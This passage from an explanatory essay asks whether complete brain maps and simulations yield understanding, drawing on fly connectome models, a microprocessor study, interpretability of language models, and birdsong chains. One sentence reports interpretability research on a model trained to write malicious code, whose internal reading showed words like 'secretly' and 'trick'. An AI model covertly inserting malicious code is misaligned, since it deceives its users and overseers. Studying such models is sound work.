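In Shiu and colleagues' model, every neuron has the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, whether it senses sugar or controls a muscle. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Real neurons differ in many other ways, which the researchers deliberately left out to see how well the model would work without them.

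Most of the shared values came from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. The signs, which set whether each connection excites or inhibits, came from a program that predicts each neuron's transmitter from its appearance in the images, together with a rule about what each transmitter does. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but Shiu and colleagues assumed, based on earlier experiments, that it always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

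They fitted only one number, W, choosing it so that the motor neuron MN9 fired at roughly 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing cells fired 100 times a second.

### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, the rostrum. In the model, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire and followed the activity through other neurons to MN9. Between 45 and 455 neurons responded, depending on how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons were stimulated.

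Since they had chosen W to make MN9 respond to sugar, it isn't surprising that it did. But W is one number for the whole brain, and it can't by itself direct the activity to the right place. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them for the real wiring. (They had tuned W to the real wiring, which gave it some advantage.)

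They then took the 200 neurons that responded most, stimulated each in turn to see whether it could drive MN9 alone, and silenced each in turn to see whether the response to sugar weakened. Forty-seven neurons could drive MN9, and fourteen of these were also needed for its normal response. This is much closer to an explanation than a simulation of 127,400 neurons is, because it identifies the few that matter for one behaviour.

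This work required knowing which cells taste sugar. Other researchers had identified most of the taste cells by their shapes. Shiu and colleagues checked these labels by grouping the cells according to their connections, and found three clusters. To identify which taste each cluster detects, they looked at the next neurons along the path, whose responses they knew from recordings in living flies. One cluster connected to neurons that respond only to sugar, and another to neurons that respond to water. They guess that the third cluster responds to salt, but little is known about that pathway.

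The wiring showed which taste cells belonged together but not which tastes they responded to, much as Kober's grid grouped Linear B signs without giving their sounds. Recordings from live flies showed which tastes the cells responded to.

### What counted as a success

Shiu and colleagues tested the model against live flies in which they could switch on one type of neuron with light. They chose 106 types from the feeding region of the brain. In the model, a type counted as a "yes" if stimulating it 50 times a second made MN9 fire at all. In the live flies, it counted as a "yes" if any of about ten flies lifted the rostrum.

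| | Flies lifted the rostrum | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted yes | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of 106 types, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92, because most neurons do nothing to the proboscis. The model's 11 "yes" predictions, in the top row, are more impressive because 10 were correct. Only 14 of the 106 types lift the rostrum, so 11 random picks would probably have included one or two of them.

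Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were right. Without the 106 types in the table, 84% were right. Nearly all the predictions are about whether something happens or which way it changes. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's actual firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

Some of the successes were new discoveries. Researchers had thought that one group of taste cells, Ir94e, attracted flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these cells would discourage feeding, that strong sugar would override this effect, and that strong bitterness would stop feeding altogether. Live flies behaved as predicted.

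Another success came from the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly excited the neuron, and recordings in flies showed the same, though from the map alone one might expect both groups to excite it. When Shiu and colleagues silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the second group became effective too. This suggests that inhibition normally weakens the second group's effect, but nobody has yet tested this in a fly.

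The model's failures are also informative. Stimulating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it did nothing in the model. Phantom seems to inhibit a cell that inhibits the feeding pathway. In the model every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had no activity to suppress. Another type, Usnea, is important for feeding in live flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted a gene needed to process neuropeptides only in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Usnea apparently relies on neuropeptides, the same kind of signal that spoiled the predictions in the worm.

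A model built from wiring, signs and one fitted number works surprisingly well for short paths between the senses and the muscles, but whether it would work well elsewhere is less clear. It leaves out learning and whether the fly is hungry. Philip Shiu also contributed to the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which still lists inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem.

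### Training the missing numbers

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues took a different approach to the unknown properties of neurons and synapses. They built a network from the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, then used deep learning to adjust the unknown properties until the network could detect movement in visual scenes. They didn't fit the model to recordings of neurons, but its predictions agreed with recordings from 26 studies.

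This result is striking because Prinz and colleagues had shown that many settings can produce the same output, so the network might easily have detected motion in a different way from a fly. The real wiring seems to have ruled out most alternatives. Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works best when each neuron connects to only a few others, as is usual in brains.

However, the researchers had to know beforehand that the circuit detects motion. In Marr's terms, they supplied the computational level, the map supplied part of the implementation, and training filled in the rest. Ila Fiete, an MIT neuroscientist whom the McGovern Institute also interviewed, sees promise in such work but says the challenge is to do it for a whole brain, since nobody knows what most of the circuits do. It is hard to see what the training task would be for the part of Marta's brain that holds Rufus, because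 "remember a brown terrier" would assume the answer.

### Flies that walk and play games

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and extends its proboscis to eat. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model is based on the one from Shiu and colleagues, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body.

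Троицкий вариант's *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen"), an article in a Russian science newspaper, describes the components of Eon's system. The map, the brain model, the model of vision, the virtual body and the physics software all existed already. Eon joined them in a loop, so that the simulated world stimulates the senses, the brain model responds, the body moves, and the senses receive new input. But the FlyWire map doesn't include muscles or legs, so Eon's engineers had to invent a way to convert neurons' firing into forces on the joints, and they partly trained it. By October 2026 the company had published technical notes and videos but no peer-reviewed paper.

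The article also describes an experiment in which Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body. They put a small network between the worm's outputs and the fly's legs and trained it to reproduce the way real flies walk. The combination, which they called a digital sphinx, walked convincingly on six legs. A worm has no legs, and its entire nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly uses to control its legs. Lifelike movement is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is right, at least when someone has trained the part that connects it to the body.

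A more complete map, the MaleCNS connectome, appeared in September 2026. It covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons. This includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. Mineault thinks this could greatly change simulations, because modellers can now follow the real wiring much further towards the legs.

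Within days people were posting videos of the fly connectome playing games, including Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, in which a player slashes at blocks in time to music. Mineault looked for the code behind these videos, and most of the projects whose code he found lacked a working loop from the senses through the fly's wiring to movement. The Beat Saber video's creator said the system had learned a single song and did not generalize to others, so it can't have relied much on what it saw. Other people had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or trained the connectome itself, and Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in those cases.

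He is glad that the public is enjoying the map, and he thinks some real science may come of it. But we would learn more from a simple check than from the videos. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, the response to sugar disappeared. If a connectome can still play Doom after someone shuffles it and repeats the training, the fly's wiring was not what made it work.

### Would a running copy need reverse engineering?

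Steven Byrnes, a researcher who tries to reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms, doubts Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that someone could emulate a brain while understanding little of it. He fully supports mapping a human connectome, but he expects people to fail if they try to emulate a brain by measuring how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, connecting simulated neurons as the map shows, and running the result.

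His main worry is that modellers who don't know what a group of cells is for can't tell whether their simulation is good enough or, if the first attempt goes wrong, which missing detail has spoiled it. He gives the example of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin. When a baby suckles, these cells fire together every few minutes, and the pulse of hormone makes the milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe, and researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce, but it took them decades to get simulated cells to do it. In the model that finally worked, the cells released chemicals from their dendrites, the branches on which neurons normally receive signals.

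Testing neurons too briefly can also mislead. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it, and some of the neurons involved seem to keep a chemical trace of the taste for up to eight hours. Someone who tested each neuron for a few seconds would miss the trace and might not be able to make sense of the measurements.

Byrnes also doubts that measuring the kinds of neuron would be less work than understanding the circuits. His opponents could reply that there are far fewer kinds of neuron than circuits, but brains contain many peculiar cells and synapses, and the number of parts that need separate study may be about as large as the number of mechanisms they make up.

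The fly model gives some support to each side. Shiu and colleagues predicted the effects of many neurons without first working out what they were for, as the roadmap would suggest. But they could diagnose the failures of Phantom and Usnea only because they already knew what those cells do in a live fly. Sandberg and Bostrom do allow for needing to know what a cell does, which is less than knowing why it does it. Byrnes's argument seems strongest when the scan is imperfect. With a perfect scan, people would not have to wonder whether it had missed something, but they would still need the right rules for every part.

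If Byrnes is right, whoever built the running copy of Marta's brain must have understood the brain's learning algorithms, the rules by which experience changes it, and the observer could use that knowledge. He thinks there must be few enough of these mechanisms to understand, since only about 20,000 protein-coding genes specify the brain and the rest of the body.

But the builders would still not understand the learned parameters, the particular settings that those rules have produced over Marta's fifty years. They could copy the settings from the scan and run them without knowing what any of them stood for. We can't learn much about this part of the problem from the worm and the fly. As Mineault points out, flies have very similar brains whose wiring determines most of what they do, while learning plays a much larger role in the cortex of mammals. Nearly any hungry fly will extend its proboscis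 to sugar, so researchers can find the cells responsible by studying other flies, but they can't find the trace of Rufus by studying other people.

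## If every part and every signal were known, would the system be understood?

The maps of the worm and the fly leave out so much, including most of the chemistry, that anyone whose prediction fails can blame the missing data. People who study a computer chip or an artificial neural network can't, because they have, in effect, the observer's two perfect copies, one still and one running. They can look up every part and connection, record every signal and repeat any experiment as often as they like.

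In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, Mark Humphries lists three conditions for understanding the brain completely. The amount to know must be finite, people must be able to access it, and they must be able to understand it. He doubts all three. A perfect copy would meet the second condition, and researchers can use chips and artificial networks to test the third.

### A chip that ran Donkey Kong

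The MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975, powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's games console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original Atari games.

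In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the simulated chip as if it were a laboratory animal, with three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. The simulation was far too slow for anyone to play the games, so the researchers let each one start up and run for ten simulated seconds.

They wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn. In outline, the chip reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right circuits. Small stores called registers hold the numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and the sum goes back to a register or to memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.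 Gao and Ganguli asked for this sort of hierarchy, and because people already know the chip's, they can check how close each method gets to it.

### What the usual methods found

Jonas and Kording had analysed part of the chip's wiring two years earlier, in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015). They chose a region containing three registers and had a program sort its transistors by their connections and the distances between them. One group contained the transistors that store a value. Two others mostly reverse a signal, and another controls when the registers exchange values with a shared set of wires.

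In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented this sorting of transistors into groups as a demonstration that the program worked. By 2017 they were calling it "superficially impressive". The groups are real, since chip designers do reuse the same patterns. But a neuroscientist might mistake them for different kinds of component, like types of cell, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The sorting also did not show what the groups were for. Jonas and Kording could say what each one did because engineers already knew the circuits in that region.

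Next they disabled each transistor in turn by holding it "on", and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, which is one too many.)

The 186 transistors that each stopped only one game belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, which aren't particular to any game. Someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors. A transistor may seem specific to Donkey Kong only because the other two games don't need its circuit before their first picture appears, and a fourth game might well need it. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made fun of this method in 2002. He imagined biologists trying to understand radios by firing metal particles at a large number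 of them and noting which damage goes with which fault.

An observer who switched off cells in Marta's running copy could easily make the same mistake. If the copy could no longer say "Rufus" after losing a group of cells, those cells might hold the memory of the dog, or they might only be needed for names or for words that start with "r".

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, which is how its firing varies with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. To measure tuning in the chip, Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as the equivalent of a neuron's electrical pulse, and plotted how often each transistor did so against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some responded most at one particular brightness. Anyone with only the recordings would probably have concluded that these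 transistors control brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they present have no direct connection with it. They think the tuning appeared because what the chip does and how the screen looks both change with the stage of the game.

The researchers had mixed results when they averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, much as a brain scanner averages over many neurons. The averages had rhythms like those of a real brain, but these were only a by-product of the computation. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another, a method called Granger causality. The test correctly suggested that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

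Finally they tried to summarise all 3,510 transistors at once. Dimensionality reduction is a family of methods for describing many signals in terms of a few. Let X be a table with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. The version they used looks for two much smaller tables, with no negative numbers in them, such that

X ≈ W × H.

Each row of H is a signal that rises and falls over time, and W shows how much each transistor follows each signal. Jonas and Kording used six signals because six gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals that engineers know to be important in the chip. Some of the six matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

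These findings are true, but they explain very little. A clock keeps the other parts in step and does none of the arithmetic, so its prominence doesn't make it central to the computation. The researchers could also recognise the clock in the six wavy lines only because they had the list of 25 signals.

### Would better experiments have worked?

Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this proved. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience at an early presentation said they had thought of the same idea years before, and others said it attacked a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", and said that in a brain "the software is the hardware". He pointed out that a brain has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, varies from one occasion to the next,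 and constantly changes through learning.

Sejnowski's remark about software seems to me the best of these objections, at least for memories. Donkey Kong is a program the chip reads from outside, so nobody could have found the game in the chip's wiring. If most neuroscientists are right about memory, what Marta has learned is in her synapses, and the copy includes them. Looking for the synapses that store her memory of Rufus therefore makes sense, unlike looking for a Donkey Kong transistor.

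The other differences would make the observer's work harder. If a spare circuit can take over, she might remove some of the cells that hold a memory and see no effect. Jonas and Kording argue that the chip should be easier to understand than a brain, since it has a few thousand parts of one type and always does the same thing in the same circumstances. They see little reason to expect these methods to reveal more about a brain than they did about the chip.

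The experiments themselves are easier to criticise. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once while starting up, so it is hard to tell what any one part contributes. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Neuro4ML, a set of online teaching materials, suggests recording from the chip while a player tries to move left, and removing several transistors at a time instead of one.

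Experiments on the fly give some reason to think this would help. Shiu and colleagues had more success when they silenced neurons one at a time, but they were studying a single reflex and already knew where it started and ended. It is much less clear how anyone would get Marta's brain to remember Rufus and do nothing else. She has to hear the question, understand it and find the words to answer, and the recordings would include all of that activity.

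Another explanation for the failure is that the methods lacked a theory. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint, argues that they lacked an idea of which structures do which jobs, rather than more data. Jonas and Kording similarly say that if they had known that microprocessors contain adders, they could have searched for one. This must be true of the chip, because engineers put the adders in, but nobody can be sure that the parts of a brain correspond to any idea that people already have. More data wouldn't entirely remove this worry either. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no single procedure can reverse engineer every circuit, even when the analyst has the circuit's full "source code", with every connection and what every part computes.

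So the study is good evidence that complete data and the standard methods are not enough to understand a system, but it isn't evidence that understanding is impossible. Jonas and Kording think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, though not with their current approaches.

### A short program and a long result

The 6502 had a design to recover, but nobody designs the details of an artificial neural network. The network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on a signal of its own. Programmers decide how to arrange the units, and a training procedure then gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well.

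Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though the trained network has millions of weights. Students can learn to understand the code, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can say how the trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights and listing its operations. They suspect that the rules by which a brain develops and learns are likewise much easier to understand than the resulting brain.

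Their argument depends on how far people can shorten a description of a system without making it useless. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. A few rules help, but however many a player learns, the missing ones still make a large difference. Networks that sort photographs of everyday objects are more like Go. Researchers in 2019 could not readily shrink them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier for people to understand than the originals.

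Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the network's knowledge comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. They note, for example, that adults know balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No one could work these facts out from a principle. Similarly, no principle of neuroscience implies that Marta's dog was brown or that he bit a postman.

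Some neuroscientists hope to summarize the brain the way physicists summarize a gas. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough for most purposes, even though nobody can track every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of its history back to birth. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns instead of how it works.

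The observer would learn nothing about Rufus from these rules, or from the learning algorithms that Byrnes hopes to find. However, the argument about compression is less damaging to her than it looks, because she doesn't need a short description of the whole system to decode a single memory. Nobody can compress an encyclopaedia to a page, but anyone who can read can look up terriers in one. She needs to know whether a trained network contains anything like separate entries, which people could find and read one at a time. That question is separate from whether the whole network can be compressed, and experiments can answer it.

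### Checking the stories

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes that neuroscientists test their methods on artificial neural networks before trusting those methods on brains. She warns that complicated systems are hard to understand but "easy to find stories in". Different analyses of the same recordings can suggest different stories, and a wrong one may feel as satisfying as the truth.

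She therefore wants researchers to test each story by experiment. They would apply a method such as dimensionality reduction, form a hypothesis about how the network works, predict the effect of a change to the network, and then make that change. If the prediction fails, the method has produced a false story. The researchers can't blame the failure on an unrecorded brain region, because they can record and alter everything.

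Lindsay thinks networks are better for this purpose than the 6502. Their units are roughly like neurons, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. Also, nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task, whereas Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked. People who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge led them there.

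Strong tuning to a stimulus can be a poor guide to a neuron's importance in processing it, although neuroscientists have long relied on it as one. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which the tuning of single units mattered far less to performance than this practice would suggest, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. Similarly, the chip's brightness-tuned transistors had no direct part in setting the brightness.

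She is also more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording. She admits there may be no satisfying account of a trained network, but thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activity.

### Reading a language model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks, especially language models. These models process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next token. At each token, the model has a long list of numbers, called an activation, which changes from layer to layer. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

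Many researchers think a model represents a concept as a feature, a pattern across many of these numbers. On this view, a model has far more features than numbers, but only a few are active at once. To find them, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a few patterns at a time. They then look at the texts that make each pattern active. If a pattern is active whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, they have a good idea of what it represents. They can interpret patterns this way because they can read the text too.

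Researchers find a circuit by tracing how features in one layer excite or inhibit features in later ones. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) recounts that the AI company Anthropic had already studied hidden reasoning steps, planning in poetry, and circuits that handle several languages in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model.

A more recent method starts from the words that a model might say. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced what they call the Jacobian lens. Suppose h is an activation in some middle layer. If they change h very slightly, the final activation changes too, both at that token and at later ones. The size and direction of this effect form a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues calculate it at many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average, J. They then read the activation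 as follows:

lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J × h)).

Here J × h estimates how h will affect the final activation, and "norm" rescales the result. U is the model's own table for turning a final activation into a score for each token, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The output ranks the words that h tends to make the model say, immediately or later. The averaging picks out words that the model is generally in a position to use, whether or not it uses them in this text.

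In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in an early layer, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the rest of the word.

The researchers decoded the intermediate step of a calculation from the model's activity, although that step appeared nowhere in the model's writing. This result also suggests that a trained network can have something like separate entries, which Lillicrap and Kording's argument left open.

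### Swapping soccer for rugby

A list of plausible words might still be one of Lindsay's pleasing stories. To test such a list, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". They then ran the model again, replacing the pattern for soccer in its activations with an equal amount of the pattern for rugby and leaving the rest unchanged. This time the answer was rugby.

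They repeated the experiment with fourteen categories, such as countries and animals. They swapped in only words that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers. After the swap, the new word was among the top five answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers could have achieved this simply by forcing a word into the output, so they also tried a different way of finding each concept. They asked the model to "Tell me about" the concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a part that a few of the lens's patterns could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variance (how much the numbers vary), and the remainder for about 93%.

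Swapping only the small part, at the same strength, put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Preventing the lens patterns for the two words from changing in later layers eliminated even that 5%. The large remainder apparently affected the answer only by first altering the small part.

This is far better evidence than Jonas and Kording had for any Donkey Kong transistor. Removing a part shows that something needed it, but changing soccer to rugby and getting "rugby" shows that the pattern has a specific, predicted effect. The result is somewhat expected, since the researchers built the lens from patterns that affect what the model says. The patterns' effect on silent reasoning is more informative. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and follow its input but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

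All this work comes from Anthropic, which also made the model. Anthropic invited outside comments, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the paper changed during their discussions with one of the researchers, partly because of their questions. Their criticism is useful, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments. Other people can try the lens on models with public weights.

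### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues found that the patterns from the lens account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. They could still explain more than 10% of its behaviour, since the swaps show that a small part can have a large effect. But they leave out most of what the model represents, including much of what it uses to read and write ordinary text. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. It can also identify only concepts that have a single token, though the researchers have begun to extend it to phrases.

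The lens can even miss information that the model is using. When the researchers gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word, it chose a word in the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. When they instead asked when the events took place, which required the model to name the tense, "past" did appear while the model was reading the same passage.

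This would seriously limit a similar method used on Marta. She can say that Rufus was brown, but she may also know how he moved or what his bark sounded like without being able to put it into words. A method that looks for what she is disposed to say would probably miss that knowledge.

A ranked list of words also leaves out much of a thought. If the list for some activity in Marta's brain began with "dog", "postman" and "bite", the observer would be close, but she couldn't tell from the list who bit whom, or whether Marta remembered the event, imagined it or feared it. Gurnee and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they studied a model that had learned to write malicious code. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick", which were valuable clues to what the model was doing, but they still had to look at the situation to see what the trick was.

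So Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism now looks partly wrong. People can identify some of what a trained network represents and check their interpretations by changing those representations. But nobody can explain a whole language model well enough for a person to predict its answers without running it, as Feynman's test would require.

Even this success relied on a lot of outside help. Gurnee and colleagues knew every operation in the network, so they could calculate the effect of a tiny change exactly. They could run the model on as many texts as they liked, and they already understood the words in its vocabulary. An observer who had only the still copy of Marta's brain, and didn't know the rules for running it, would have none of these advantages.

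### The code that nobody has for a brain

People who study an artificial network also have the program that made it, so they can look up the learning rules that Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying. Nobody has such a program for a brain. A map of the brain could reveal some of what a programmer already knows, so it could be more useful to a neuroscientist than the comparison with artificial networks suggests.

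In 2016, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording noted in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* that neuroscientists concentrate on detailed codes and circuits, whereas people who build artificial networks mostly start with a simple network and train it to reduce a cost function, a measure of how badly it performs.

In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone tells Dwarkesh Patel that the main ingredients of an artificial network are its architecture, learning algorithm, initial state and cost functions. He says neuroscientists don't know which learning algorithm the brain uses or even how its areas connect, which makes it very hard to get to the truth about any of it. A neuroscientist could learn the brain's architecture from a wiring diagram, whereas the programmer of an artificial network already knows its architecture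 because she chose it.

Marblestone suspects that cost functions are the most important ingredient, and that evolution built many complicated ones into the brain. He draws on Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. Marblestone's Asterisk essay, *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, describes the steering part as mostly hardwired. This part sets the goals and rewards, and so determines what the learning part has to learn.

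In the interview, Marblestone uses the example of a spider to explain how the two might connect. The steering part makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Cells in a learning area, perhaps the amygdala, come to predict the flinch from other activity in the brain. Since their inputs include abstract concepts, these cells can respond to the words "there's a spider on your back" even if the person has never heard them before. Marblestone calls this account very speculative.

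If it is roughly right, the map would give the observer some starting points in the brain. The cells that produce a flinch are innate, so they are probably similar from person to person, and she could learn to recognise them from studies of other people. She could then trace the connections back to the cells in Marta's brain that learned to predict a flinch. Suppose Marta has been nervous of growling dogs ever since Rufus bit the postman. The observer might find the cells responsible and know that they signal something alarming, without asking Marta. To find out that the alarming thing was a dog, she would have to trace the connections further back, into cells whose roles depend on what Marta has learned, and studies of other people would help much less there.

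## Can a memory be read from a brain's wiring alone?

Studies of other people help the observer least with the parts of Marta's brain that her own experience has shaped. Seung, who compared a connectome to a book of memories, proposed a way to read such parts without recording the brain's activity. His method uses the connections in a single brain and an assumed rule about which neurons connect to which. His main example is birdsong.

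### How a finch might store its song

A young male zebra finch learns one song from an adult and sings it for the rest of his life. The song repeats a motif that lasts between half a second and a second. Singing depends on a brain area called HVC, which sends signals to another area, RA, which drives the neurons that control the vocal muscles. An HVC neuron that projects to RA fires a single short burst during each motif, at the same point every time to within a millisecond. Different neurons fire at different points, so together their bursts cover the whole motif.

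One explanation is that the neurons form a chain. If each neuron excites the ones that should fire slightly later, activity will run through HVC like a row of falling dominoes, and the bird's memory of when to do what will consist of the order of the neurons in the chain.

This order isn't visible in the tissue, because neurons that fire one after the other may be far apart in HVC. But if the neurons form a chain, it should be possible to work out the order from their connections, since most of these will run from a neuron to others that fire soon afterwards. Seung therefore suggested treating the firing times as unknowns and looking for the times that best fit the connections. He thought that predicting the order correctly would be a kind of "mind-reading".

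### Putting four neurons in order

Let Cᵢⱼ be 1 if neuron j connects to neuron i, and 0 if it doesn't. Let tᵢ be the unknown time at which neuron i fires. The method chooses the times that make this quantity as small as possible:

Q = ½ Σ Cᵢⱼ (tᵢ − tⱼ − 1)²

Ideally, every connection leads to a neuron that fires exactly one step later. Each connection that deviates from this adds a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation. Pairs of neurons without a connection add no penalty.

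At the minimum, a tiny change to any one of the times makes no difference to Q. Writing this condition down for every neuron gives a set of ordinary linear equations:

L t = d_in − d_out

Here d_in is the number of connections that enter each neuron and d_out is the number that leave it. L is a table with a row and a column for each neuron. Its diagonal holds each neuron's total number of connections, and it has −1 wherever two different neurons share a connection.

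Suppose someone traces four neurons in a scan and labels them A, B, C and D in the order she finds them. She also finds four connections: C to A, A to D, D to B and C to D.

| Neuron | In | Out | In − out | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2t_A − t_C − t_D = 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | t_B − t_D = 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2t_C − t_A − t_D = −2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3t_D − t_A − t_B − t_C = 1 |

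Adding the same amount to every time would change none of these equations, so she can set t_C = 0. The equation for A then gives t_D = 2t_A, and the equation for C gives t_A + t_D = 2, so t_A = 2/3 and t_D = 4/3. The equation for B gives t_B = t_D + 1 = 7/3. The neurons therefore fire in the order C, A, D, B.

The order is right, but the times aren't evenly spaced, because the connection from C to D skips over A and pulls D towards C.

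Adding one stray connection that runs backwards, from B to C, changes the solution to 0 for C, 1/4 for both A and B, and 1/2 for D. B should be last, but it now ties with A, and D is last instead. In a network this small, one bad connection is enough to produce the wrong order.

### Fifty neurons and some stray connections

Seung tried the method on a simulated chain of 50 neurons. Each neuron connected to the next five, and every other possible connection had a 1% chance of existing. That makes 235 chain connections and, on average, about 22 stray ones. He shuffled the neurons, solved the equations, and sorted the neurons by the resulting times. The new order was worse than the original, but the chain was plainly visible again.

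To check that the method did not find chains everywhere, he also tested it on the same number of connections placed at random. This time it could not produce a good order.

The method failed when stray connections were more common, and a real brain may well have more than 1%. Seung thinks it would be better to look for the times that make the whole pattern of connections most probable. This would also take account of missing connections, which Q ignores. If a proposed order has two neurons firing one after the other but they don't connect, that is evidence against the order. But the calculation is much harder, because a computer can get stuck on an answer that no small change improves, even though a very different answer would be better.

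A map that shows only which neurons connect could also hide a real chain. Strong connections might run forwards while many weak ones run backwards, and the method would count them all equally. Researchers can estimate a synapse's strength from its size, so an observer with a detailed copy could give strong connections more weight.

An observer who allows herself enough rules can find a pattern in any wiring diagram, much as Gordon found poems in the Knossos inventories. Seung recommends a standard statistical check. The observer sets aside some pairs of neurons, works out the rule and the firing times from the remaining pairs, and then predicts which of the pairs she set aside are connected. If she has merely invented a pattern, her predictions should be inaccurate.

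### Looking for the chain in real birds

Recordings from singing finches fit the idea that neurons fire in a chain. In a chain, each neuron's voltage should rise suddenly when the neurons before it fire. Long, Jin and Fee (2010), in *Support for a synaptic chain model of neuronal sequence generation*, recorded the voltage inside HVC neurons during song and found a sharp rise a few milliseconds before each burst, with no sign of the slow build-up that some rival models predicted.

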